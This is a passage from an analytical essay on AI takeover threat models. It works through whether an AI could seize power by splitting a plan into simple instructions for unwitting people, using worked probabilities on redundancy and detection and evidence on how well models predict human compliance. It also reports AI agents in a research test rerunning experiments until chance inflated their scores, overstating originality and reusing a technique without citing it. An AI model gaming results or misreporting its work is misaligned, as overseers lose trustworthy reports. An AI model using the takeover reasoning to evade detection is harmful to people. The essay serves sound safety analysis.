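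They add that AI systems grow much faster than brains did. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. This example is also some evidence against their argument. A thousandfold increase is about five quadruplings, and although GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-2, it did not surpass humans the way humans surpassed chimpanzees. But parameters are not equivalent to brain size, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

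Ngo explained the difference between humans and chimpanzees without assuming any major change in how their brains work. Humans have bigger brains and a set of small adaptations for learning from others, such as infants' attention to language and tendency to mimic. They also grow up with the accumulated knowledge of earlier generations. On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but evolution never directed it towards technology because they had no growing body of knowledge to learn from. Once humans had one, their abilities rose sharply. AI systems have learned from human culture from the start, so we shouldn't expect later systems to get the same sudden gain from it.

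He predicted from this that chimpanzees could do a range of manual jobs if they had our adaptations for learning from others and were raised in a culture as rich as ours. He also predicted that a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence would be better at science than we are if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. And he predicted that if an AI were trained only to answer questions and did so as well as a human, acting in the world would be about as hard for it as science would be for chimpanzees.

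Nobody can test the first two predictions. Beth Barnes, another researcher who commented on the discussion, questioned the third. She thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. If so, a system that answers questions well is closer to acting well than Ngo's comparison suggests.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from Ngo's explanation. He said that if culture or communication produced a threshold in human history, then thresholds tend to turn up in complicated histories, and AI's history will probably contain some too, though different ones. He suggested that one might come from developers' ability to run more of an AI, since human brains can't be enlarged or joined together. Ngo replied that it was hard to make neural networks use more computing power once they were trained. Yudkowsky expected somebody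 to invent kinds of AI without that limit, and he was right. Developers have since trained models that reason at length before answering, and these models give better answers when they use more computing power.

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects to the whole analogy. He argues that the main differences between humans and chimpanzees today are symbolic language and technology that builds on itself, and that each was a one-time step from nothing to something. For example, physicists can already predict planetary motion very accurately, so a better mind could only refine those predictions. He also points out that most of the change came long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Early humans had roughly our brains but none of our science, so changes in individual brains can't explain the difference by themselves.

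Vinding uses chess to question the idea that human ability occupies a narrow band. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997, while hardware became about a million times more powerful. A human beginner has an Elo rating of around 300, the highest rating a human has reached is 2882, and estimates for perfect play are around 3600. On that scale, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

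The chess figures are good evidence against the view that AI must pass from village idiot to Einstein almost overnight. They are weaker evidence about what lies above Einstein, because chess has a ceiling that persuasion and engineering may not have. And a 700-point gap at the top of the scale still leaves the world champion with an expected score below 2 per cent. Vinding is probably right that humans could understand a more capable AI in general terms, through physics, economics and game theory, in a way that chimpanzees can't understand us, but grandmasters still lose to chess programs even though they understand in general terms how the programs beat them.

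The supplement concedes part of Vinding's point. It says that language and science transformed human life but may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some of both from the beginning. It says something else might, such as better long-term memory, or a combination of abilities that works only once each is good enough. A threshold is therefore still possible, but the chimpanzee comparison no longer shows what to look for.

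### People filling the gaps

Ngo's more general reason for expecting few thresholds in AI's effects was that people will do whatever AI can't. If an AI can write a program but not decide what the program should do, a person decides. When the AI learns to decide that too, the improvement is moderate, because a person was already doing that work. Early humans had nobody to do what they couldn't. Ngo said they would have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

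Yudkowsky said that his view already included something like this. He expected people to smooth out AI's effects only while AI still needed them, and he expected AI to have little effect on economic growth until it could bypass the human economy altogether. Before then, companies would add one superhuman ability to an otherwise human industry, collect the profits and attempt nothing more ambitious.

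Amdahl's law, a simple formula from computing, shows how both could be right. Suppose AI does a share f of some work almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The work as a whole then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. It goes twice as fast if AI does half of it, ten times as fast at 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. The remaining human work limits the overall speed, so each new ability makes only a modest difference until AI does nearly all the work, when automating a few more per cent can make it many times faster.

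In late 2026, people are still filling many gaps in what AI can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a later round, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

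Inside AI companies the gaps may be narrower. According to The Decoder, Anthropic stated in June 2026 that humans made a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in the incremental research its Claude models can handle. If the human decisions also took a single-digit percentage of the time, which is a large assumption, Amdahl's law would put that work on the steep part of the curve, where automating slightly more of it would speed it up a lot. But Anthropic's figure excludes major changes of approach, where people may contribute most.

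When people fill gaps in an AI's abilities, they also get a chance to notice what it is doing. If an AI needs a person for every tenth step of a harmful plan, that person has a chance to stop it at each of those steps, but only if they can recognise the step as part of something harmful.

### "Human level" as a stand-in

Both sides often use human-level ability as a reference point, but some critics think it is only a stand-in for the specific capabilities that matter. An AI might become able to speed up AI research, pursue its own goals, transform the economy or threaten a takeover, and each could happen at a different time. None of them obviously requires matching humans at everything. For instance, an AI could break into a power grid even if it were bad at recognising faces, which people are unusually good at.

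AI can also make up for a weakness with a strength. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents, but won by searching through far more moves. Go programs that could beat the best humans later turned out to have a weakness that let intermediate players beat them. Someone who knew of this weakness in advance might have concluded that the programs could never beat the best humans.

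An AI's lack of an ability is therefore reassuring only if a dangerous plan would require that ability and nothing else could take its place. Human-level ability may not be enough for danger either. An AI as good as one human researcher would speed up research only as much as one more researcher, unless it was also cheaper, faster or easier to copy. This criticism implies that there are several thresholds rather than one, and that they may be reached in any order. Each could still be absolute, but general intelligence would be a less useful warning sign than tests of particular abilities.

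### The evidence from 2026

Ngo and Yudkowsky both made predictions about mathematics. In September 2021 Ngo wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research while still far from full generality. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine with" something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics until AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

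The proof fits both predictions, so it does little to decide between them. Both men also thought mathematics was shallower than science. Ngo had guessed that mathematics would be like Go, which a program can master without understanding much else. The proof is evidence against a cruder version of the threshold view, in which any system capable of such work must already be general enough to take over the world.

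Scientific research is a better test. In a later conversation, Ngo argued that AI would surpass people of low ability at research before it became general. Yudkowsky suspected that systems without much general intelligence would stay below even the village idiot. He couldn't rule out that five years later people would somehow be using shallow systems to write correct science papers, but he would be surprised. If that happened, he would suspect that the systems had become deeper than was safe.

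Five years later, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported a direct test in which researchers at Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. They compared the agents' work with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which the first two models tested had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

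GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, after adjusting for slower training, and seems to have copied older methods to do so. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Their reports also overstated the methods' originality.

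The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without mentioning its source, but did not fully match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are obstacles. They also note that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

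The result is a problem for Yudkowsky's suspicion about the village idiot. A person of low ability with no training in the field could not have written the code, let alone achieved the 15 per cent gain. Either these models lack general intelligence, and systems without it can do more research than he expected, or they have it and the dangerous level must be higher, since no catastrophe has followed. He could accept the second option, because he has said that the step up to Einstein's level was the one that worried him. But the longer capable systems remain below the dangerous level, the more useful work people could do with them first, as Ngo hopes.

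The gap between the Riemann proof and the Epoch result is also relevant to the red and blue cars, because skill at one kind of hard intellectual work did not bring equal skill at another. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly reports that agents do well on research tasks where success is easy to verify. When they took on the central questions of two unpublished papers, they did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Developers can train a system on millions of proof attempts checked by computer, but they can't do the same for judgement about which research question is worth asking. AI may therefore gain the abilities that are easiest to check first, even if harder-to-check abilities share the same deep methods. Taking over the world is very hard to practise in this way, though breaking into computers and persuading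 one person at a time are much easier to practise.

Yudkowsky's own criterion was the ability to learn new domains, and recent evidence on that is more favourable to him. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 are the first AI models to improve substantially from one attempt to the next when playing the same board game ten times. A board game is a small domain, but learning from experience is one of the abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares suggested might be the missing piece. Developers may also find the next such change harder to foresee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

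## The argument from simple instructions, premise by premise

The argument that a general system could act through people, with no body and no great lead over anyone, has five premises:

1. The system can devise a plan that people could not have devised.
2. The plan splits into steps simple enough for people to follow.
3. People will follow them.
4. The system can predict that they will.
5. Nobody able to stop the plan recognises the whole of it in time.

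If all five premises hold, the system can cause an outcome that people would have prevented if they had understood it. No single premise is alarming. For example, a navigation app relies on drivers to follow its directions and predicts that most will.

These premises are a reconstruction. The argument would most likely appear in a later 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky about scientific reasoning and pivotal acts, but they never discuss there whether people would follow an AI's instructions. They come closest when Yudkowsky asks why a system able to invent nanotechnology would fail to notice humans. That is a reason to expect the system to know about people, but it doesn't settle what people would do when the system wrote to them.

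Yudkowsky comes closer in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect a catastrophe. One of the dangerous systems on the list is "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" and can exchange messages with them. Another entry involves a helper who has "no idea they're dealing with an AGI". He also thinks a system much smarter than humans could probably get around them just by producing outputs for them to look at, especially if it has trained on terabytes of internet text. The list is mostly about systems far ahead of people, even if "smart enough" sounds like a threshold, so it gives little support to the idea that a system could do the same without a lead.

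### Two versions of the argument

People might carry out a plan they asked for. For example, a company could ask an AI how to build a better factory, then build it. They might also carry out pieces of a plan they have never heard of, because each person has received one ordinary-looking request from a stranger.

People readily follow a plan they asked for, because they want the result. They also bring their own money, equipment and authority. The system doesn't have to hide, but its plan is written down, and anyone involved can read it. The danger is that they misunderstand what it would lead to.

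When the people following instructions don't know about the plan, nobody sees the whole of it, so the system needs less ingenuity to disguise its aim. But it has to find strangers, persuade or pay them, and contact them without its owners noticing.

Shah stated the condition for the requested version in his exchange with Yudkowsky. If a system only states plans, he wrote, a plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people executing it don't realise it leads somewhere they didn't want to go. Yudkowsky denied that leaving the execution to people was a significant improvement. He thought that plans powerful enough to save the world when people execute them are also powerful enough to be dangerous, and that if the plans are too weak to save the world, the system is no more useful than a rock.

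Ngo objected to a different sentence in Shah's draft, which suggested that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would act only on the good plans. Ngo thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world. If so, some of them might carry out a plan knowing exactly where it leads. The AI would not have to deceive them, so their case has more to do with misuse than with this argument.

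### A planner that only writes plans down

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the requested version at length on 8 September 2021. Ngo described a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at, instead of carrying them out.

Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show people. If it chose plans for their results, he couldn't see why it mattered that the results came through "the causal systems called humans". So he remarked that a system that designs nanomachines is not obviously safer if a person retypes its output into an email.

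His example favours his conclusion, because a person who copies out thousands of symbols without understanding them adds only delay. But someone who reads a plain-English plan to rent a warehouse and hire forty people might ask what the warehouse is for. As Shah argued, how much safety a person adds depends on how well they can judge what they are given.

Ngo then proposed a planner that would find the best plan for an imaginary situation somebody described, without trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, but he doubted that ordinary training would produce it. He also pointed out that somebody could give it the real world as its imaginary situation, which would make it as dangerous as the agent Ngo wanted to avoid, with no other change to the system.

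Making a plan involves both solving a problem and getting people to carry out the solution. Ngo next asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will act on its plan. He thought it might help to limit the system's output to a short, high-level description.

Yudkowsky answered that 1 per cent is far too much. He argued that a system that designs nanomachines would be lethal if it spent that much of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. He later added that some training method might achieve this, but he didn't expect people to find it in time.

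He also disagreed with Ngo about the source of the danger, which he thought was how hard the system had to work to find the plan. He could easily write a perfectly safe program that prints a short, high-level message telling Ngo to save the world. If a short plan would work and people could follow it, why hadn't they already thought of it? If they couldn't have thought of it, the system must have understood many complicated things that they don't, and a plan built on that understanding could easily have results they didn't intend.

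This reply is persuasive about why a useful planner has to be powerful, but less so about whether people could check the planner's work, because an answer can be hard to find and still easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number may take months, but anyone with a computer can multiply them in an instant. If plans were as easy to check, people could leave the search to the system and reject the bad results.

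MIRI argues that plans are different because they take effect in a world that people only partly understand. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't tell why the air would come out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics. But they could refuse to build the machine, or build one and try it in an empty barn. Yudkowsky would object that people who refuse every plan they can't follow lose most of what they wanted the system for. The argument works only if people won't accept that loss, and some would, even though it is serious.

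People who check plans also make mistakes that a system can learn. Developers often train AI on human ratings, and Yudkowsky points out that raters make predictable errors. A system that learns to predict their ratings also learns which bad plans they tend to approve. Ngo had already suggested in the September conversation that feedback on plans might teach a system to make plans that get good feedback, whether or not the plans are good.

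### A harmless errand in twenty steps

A plan that relies on helpers who don't know about it usually needs many of them, so small chances of refusal or discovery add up. Suppose somebody organises a surprise party entirely by message and splits the work into 20 errands, such as booking a hall, collecting a cake and bringing a ladder for the lights. The party needs all 20, and it is ruined if any helper works out the plan and tells the guest of honour.

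If the organiser asks one person to do each errand, and each does it with probability 0.9, the chance that all 20 errands get done is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. A plan can therefore fail most of the time even though almost everybody is helpful.

The organiser could instead ask three people at once to do each errand. An errand then fails only if all three fail to do it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. The chance that all 20 get done is 0.999^20, or 98 per cent. Some errands may be done more than once, but the plan is now much more reliable than the people in it.

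She has also sent 60 requests instead of 20, and each gives somebody another chance to guess. If each request has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the party, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99^60, or 55 per cent. Multiplying this by the 98 per cent gives a 54 per cent chance of success. If each request has a 5 per cent chance of revealing the party, the chance of success falls to about 5 per cent.

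| People asked per errand | No detection | 1% detection per request | 5% detection per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 82% | 55% | 11% |
| 3 | 98% | 54% | 5% |

Assigning a second person to each errand helps a great deal. Adding a third makes almost no difference when the chance of detection is 1 per cent, and does harm when it is 5 per cent, because the extra risk of discovery outweighs the extra reliability.

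The organiser does better if she waits for a refusal before asking somebody else, because she then needs only about 22 requests to get all 20 errands done. If each request has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the party, 89.1 per cent of requests lead to a completed errand and 9.9 per cent to a refusal, after which she asks again. The probability that an errand gets done before anyone discovers the party is therefore 0.891/0.901, or 98.9 per cent, and the probability that all 20 do is 80 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of detection per request, the probability for all 20 falls to 32 per cent. Waiting for refusals takes longer, and she has to find out whether each helper did the errand.

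### When the chances are not independent

These calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the outcomes are independent. Knowing that one person refused, or guessed the secret, must not change the probability that the next person will do the same.

Failures to follow instructions often have a shared cause. Suppose 5 per cent of errands are impossible, perhaps because the shop has closed, and people fail to do the others about 5 per cent of the time. Compliance is then about 90 per cent overall. If failures were independent, asking three people to do each errand would complete a plan of twenty errands 98 per cent of the time. Here it does so only 36 per cent of the time, because sending more people doesn't help when the shop is closed.

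A shared cause can also help the organiser. If all the helpers belong to one club, they may all trust her or all distrust her. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they trust her and do whatever she asks, one person per errand is enough to give her a 90 per cent chance of success, up from 12 per cent.

Discoveries are even less likely to be independent, because helpers talk to each other. The person with the ladder might learn nothing alone but guess everything after meeting the person with the cake. Twenty helpers form 190 pairs, while sixty form 1,770. If each pair has a one in a thousand chance of working it out together, the chance that no pair does is 83 per cent with twenty helpers and 17 per cent with sixty. A helper who works it out can also warn the others, making them all refuse.

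But if a single automatic filter screens all sixty messages, it may miss every one for the same reason, which leaves the defenders with closer to one chance than sixty. The result depends heavily on whether the people and systems keeping watch share information, whether they share blind spots, and how good each of them is.

### Which premises need a lead

The system can get by with a crude model of human behaviour, because the organiser needs to know only roughly how many helpers will fail, not which ones. Even a wrong estimate may not matter much. If true compliance is 80 per cent instead of 90, the plan with three people per errand still succeeds 85 per cent of the time, before allowing for discovery, while the success rate of the plan with one person per errand drops from 12 per cent to 1 per cent. Precise prediction matters more when a plan depends on one particular person, such as an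 official whose signature nobody else can provide. For most errands, it is enough to know that people usually comply, and a general system would learn that from almost any large collection of text.

Splitting up the work doesn't obviously require a capability lead either. Managers do it every day, and people regularly do work they could not have devised. In the conversation about scientific reasoning, Yudkowsky accepted that a mechanic without a physics degree may be able to work on an engine that somebody else designed using principles discovered even earlier. Whether people comply depends on them and on the request, though a more persuasive system might get more people to comply.

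The other two premises compare the system with people. The system must be better at planning than people are to devise a plan they could not have devised. For nobody to recognise the plan in time, the system must either be more capable than the people watching or be able to hide the plan from them.

Dividing up the work can provide some of that concealment. During the Second World War, most of the workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know they were helping to make an atomic bomb. Their managers didn't have to be more intelligent than they were. But the government protected the project's secrecy and punished leaks, and a rogue AI wouldn't have that help because it would be hiding from governments.

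The argument therefore shows that a system may not need a body, but it doesn't show that the system could succeed without a lead in capability. Its defenders can reply that the plan doesn't have to be beyond human understanding. Even if the AI couldn't invent new technology or improve itself, and every step was something people already do, such as earning money or hiring staff, it might still succeed if it worked much faster than people and could run many copies of itself. It might not even need secrecy, because people who noticed the danger might not act in time. They could spend months arguing about what to do, while others made money from the AI and opposed shutting it down.

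This reply removes the need for a brilliant plan and weakens the need for concealment. But it relies on large advantages in speed and numbers, which are also relative gaps. Its defenders also have to explain why no rival AI with the same advantages would oppose the system. If such rivals exist, the outcome depends on how the two sides compare, as the relative view predicts.

### Why people haven't already done it

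If simple instructions were enough to take over the world, somebody would probably have done it already, since anyone with a telephone can give instructions. Yudkowsky made the same point about good plans when he asked Ngo why, if people could devise and follow one, they hadn't already. His question applies at least as well to plans for seizing power, since many people have wanted to seize it.

One answer is that human organisers can hold only a few conversations at once, need sleep, and eventually die. To reach more people they need deputies, who may have ambitions of their own or report them to the police. An AI could hold thousands of conversations through copies of itself, without human deputies. The copies would still have to coordinate, but coordination might be easier for them than for rival humans.

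People have also taken control of countries by getting others to obey them. They generally did so from a position in a party or an army, often over years, with supporters who knew whom they were following and expected to benefit. These cases are good evidence that gaining great power through people doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but much weaker evidence that strangers would hand over such power by following unexplained requests.

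The objection therefore succeeds against a system that can organise only as much as one person can. It doesn't rule out a system that is no cleverer than a person but can run a hundred thousand copies of itself. That system would have a lead in how much it could organise, even if no copy had better ideas than a human.

### Dependence on people

A system that acts through people also depends on them. They run the power stations and make the chips, so they could shut it down by stopping work, and it would harm itself by harming them. People who do what an AI can't do itself have leverage over it, as well as a chance to see what it is doing.

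This is a strong objection to any scenario in which an AI kills everyone soon after it escapes control. Without people to run them, electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and most data centres would fail with them. The AI would first need machines to do the essential work. Building them might take years, and people could notice and respond during that time.

Those who find this less reassuring reply that an AI doesn't need the whole economy. It might survive on a few machines that power and repair themselves, and then rebuild slowly, since it would be in no hurry. This disagreement is largely about hardware. Someone who expects advanced AI to need huge data centres, rather than a few chips and solar panels, will think it depends on people for a long time.

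Yudkowsky of MIRI makes a bolder claim, that a system with sufficiently high cognitive powers and a reasonable channel to the outside world could develop, without much difficulty, overpowering capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. It would then need people only at the start. But the system would have to invent technology that people don't have, so the claim again assumes a large lead.

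An AI's dependence on people protects them much less if the AI wants control and is content to keep them alive. Rulers and employers have power over the people they depend on. An employer needs a workforce but can usually replace any one employee. Workers have leverage when they stop together, which requires them to know whom they are working for and agree to act. People who don't know they are part of a plan can't organize in this way. Their refusals are like the missing cakes and ladders in the surprise party example, because the system can ask somebody else.

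People can also come to depend on the AI. If many of them rely on it for income or essential services, shutting it down will hurt them, and some will resist. The AI still needs people's help at that point, but they have less leverage over it because withdrawing that help would hurt them.

### Skill and feedback

Instructions leave out much of what skilled people know. A recipe can't fully describe how dough should feel, and a technician may need months of practice to get a delicate procedure to work. Problems also come up that the instructions don't cover, such as a double-booked hall or a ladder that is too short.

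In his first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky made a similar point about bureaucracies. He said reality is so complicated that an effective book of regulations would need an unmanageable number of rules for different situations. He was explaining why pursuing a goal works better than following fixed rules, but the same reasoning counts against a plan that consists of a fixed list of simple instructions.

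In his notes on the second conversation, Soares replied by suggesting that people picture a system that watches what happens and plans again, rather than a single finished plan. Replanning is easier because the system has to deal only with the problems that are beginning to arise. He counted an AI and humans who replan together as a plan in the same sense, since they can succeed only if they keep correcting course towards the same target. Individual instructions could then stay simple, because the system would send a new one whenever something changed.

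This answers much of the objection, but it requires more communication. Suppose each of the 20 errands takes five messages instead of one, and each message has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the party. Even if every helper performs perfectly, the party stays secret only 37 per cent of the time. The system also has to rely on what people tell it, and an unskilled helper may not know which details are worth reporting.

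Skilled helpers would need fewer messages, but there are fewer of them, so they are harder to replace. They are also more likely to understand what their work is for, and to ask questions when its purpose doesn't make sense. So when the work is difficult, the premise that the steps are simple and the premise that nobody recognises the plan tend to fail together.

Some physical work also requires trial and error. Yudkowsky himself stressed in the conversation about scientific reasoning that real tests take a lot of resources and that simulating them may take an impossible amount of computation. He was explaining why narrow AI would struggle to invent nanotechnology, but a more general system would face the same obstacles whenever it couldn't work out the answer in advance.

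He expects a much smarter system to need fewer tests because it would learn more from each one. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But a game of Go takes very little computation to simulate, so AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed. A system that had to wait for people to mix, build or repair something could not practise that fast. If it learned no more from each attempt than a human expert does, it would need about as many attempts as the expert.

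## How well AI predicts what people will do

The argument from simple instructions assumes that a system can predict whether people will follow them. How hard this is depends on what the system has to predict. A group's average behavior is easier to predict than one person's behavior, so an insurer knows roughly how many of its drivers will crash next year but has little idea which ones. Predicting how someone will react to a message the system has written is a different task from both.

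An AI that splits a plan into simple steps for different people (an instruction chain) may only need to predict how the group will behave on average. It needs to know roughly how many helpers will refuse, but not which ones, unless the plan depends on one particular person.

People's reactions to the system's own messages are the hardest to learn from text. The web contains many opinions, but it seldom records who read a particular message and what they did next. Nobody can observe what any one person would have done without the message, so researchers run experiments that compare groups. People's reactions also depend on who they think sent the message.

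### Predicting a group

GPT-4, now an old model, could predict fairly well which of several messages would work best. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology describes a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. Her team took 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants and gave GPT-4 the experimental messages, the survey questions and descriptions of imaginary respondents. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, but the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. If a reminder raised compliance from 60 to 65 per cent, a model with this bias would predict about 70, but it could still pick the better of two reminders.

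*The AI interviewer* summarises two other tests. In one, GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where an effect depends on something else, as when a reminder works only on young people. In the other, language models predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78 per cent accuracy. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated participants also got the direction of effects right in three foreign-policy experiments, some of which involved groups.

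Most of these tests measure how well AI predicts people's answers to questions. Actions can be much harder to predict, as *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found with trials of ways to encourage vaccination. Models without data from the trial itself misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted treatment effects varied erratically in size and even direction.

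An error that large would ruin even a plan that tolerates small errors. Suppose a system expects 90 per cent of people to do an errand but only 15 per cent will. Even with three people assigned to each of 20 errands, the chance that all the errands get done is about one in 190 million. But the system could discover its mistake by making about ten requests, which would be enough to tell 15 per cent from 90. If each request had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the trial would expose it about 10 per cent of the time. A system that can run a few trials doesn't need a very good model of people to estimate how often they comply on average.

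### Predicting one person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", language models that each imitate one real person. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, thinking skills and attitudes to money. In 19 studies, the researchers put new questions to 1,784 of these people and to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes registered in advance, such as whether someone would share a particular article.

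The study measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The study also measured the correlation across people, which is high if people who give higher answers tend to have twins that give higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
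| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The digital twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. Giving the twins the 500 answers did not make them significantly more accurate than giving them 14 facts such as age, education and income. The answers did help the twins to rank people, but the correlation was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concluded that a model can have a low average error on personality questionnaires simply by staying close to what people in general would answer.

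Replacing the twins' underlying model, GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the overall results. The twins weren't even very good at estimating group averages. Peng and colleagues calculate that an average based on twins was about as accurate as the average of ten real people.

Some of the twins' errors would matter to a planner. They tended to answer correctly when the people they were modeled on didn't, so a system that relied on them might overestimate its helpers. They also showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stick with a preselected option) in a classic experiment that their training data probably described, but not in a new experiment on the same effect.

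Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) later trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results, as described in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, mostly answers to questionnaires, Chiron predicted individuals' responses with an average accuracy of 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. This is a clear improvement over those models, but it still leaves a lot about individuals unpredicted. The scores can't be compared with those in the twin study, which used a different measure.

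### Centaur and its critics

A system can predict people better if it sees what they have just done. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built to predict people's next choice in psychology experiments. The researchers made Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on records of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Many of the experiments were simple games, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines that pay out at different rates.

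The researchers set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for psychologists' specialised models. (These figures are calculated from the average log-likelihoods the researchers report.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat Llama on games with a new story or an extra option, and on logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

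A model can predict a person's next choice without being able to imitate that person over many choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swap after 50 rounds. The rule that a player will repeat their last choice predicts correctly most of the time. But a simulated player that follows this rule will stay with the same machine after the swap, while real players switch.

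Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted a simulated learner's choices in this game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it reacted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. In another game, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as well as people when it played by itself (54.1 points to 52.8). Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and found that Centaur played it differently from people, who explored more when they had more rounds left, while Centaur didn't.

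*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur by replacing the instructions for four experiments with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur should then have predicted J every time, but it still predicted the real participants' choices better than the specialised models did. It seems to have relied largely on patterns in the sequence of choices, though it did better with the true instructions.

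Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing about the mind, which matters to psychologists but less to a manipulator, who could use a prediction without understanding why it works. Reliance on shallow patterns is a bigger problem for a manipulator when the situation is new. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found that models that predict behaviour from task descriptions can fail badly under new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship, and that standard tests miss these failures. However, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed on Centaur's simulated choices can generalise to real people.

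Centaur is good at predicting single choices, which would suit the replanning that Soares described. A system that waits for each reply before sending its next instruction needs to predict only the next reaction, not the long series it would have to simulate to write a complete plan in advance.

### The noise ceiling

People don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose someone takes the stairs on 60 per cent of mornings and the lift on the rest, and nothing indicates in advance which they will choose. The best strategy is to predict the stairs every day, which will be right 60 per cent of the time. A far more intelligent system with the same information would do no better. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

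More information can raise the limit on predictive accuracy. If the person takes the lift whenever she has slept badly, a system with access to her sleep tracker could predict her choice correctly more often. Some behaviour therefore looks random only because the system lacks information, and surveillance can provide information that greater intelligence alone can't.

Researchers often estimate the upper limit on prediction accuracy by asking people the same questions twice. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, these simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people did two weeks later.

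This comparison is useful, but people's consistency is not a strict upper limit on how accurately a system can predict their answers. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time, varying at random. Two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), but a system that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time. A system can also score highly relative to people's consistency by predicting what most people say. An earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used gave a similar figure, 88 per cent, although the twins' predictions barely distinguished one person from another.

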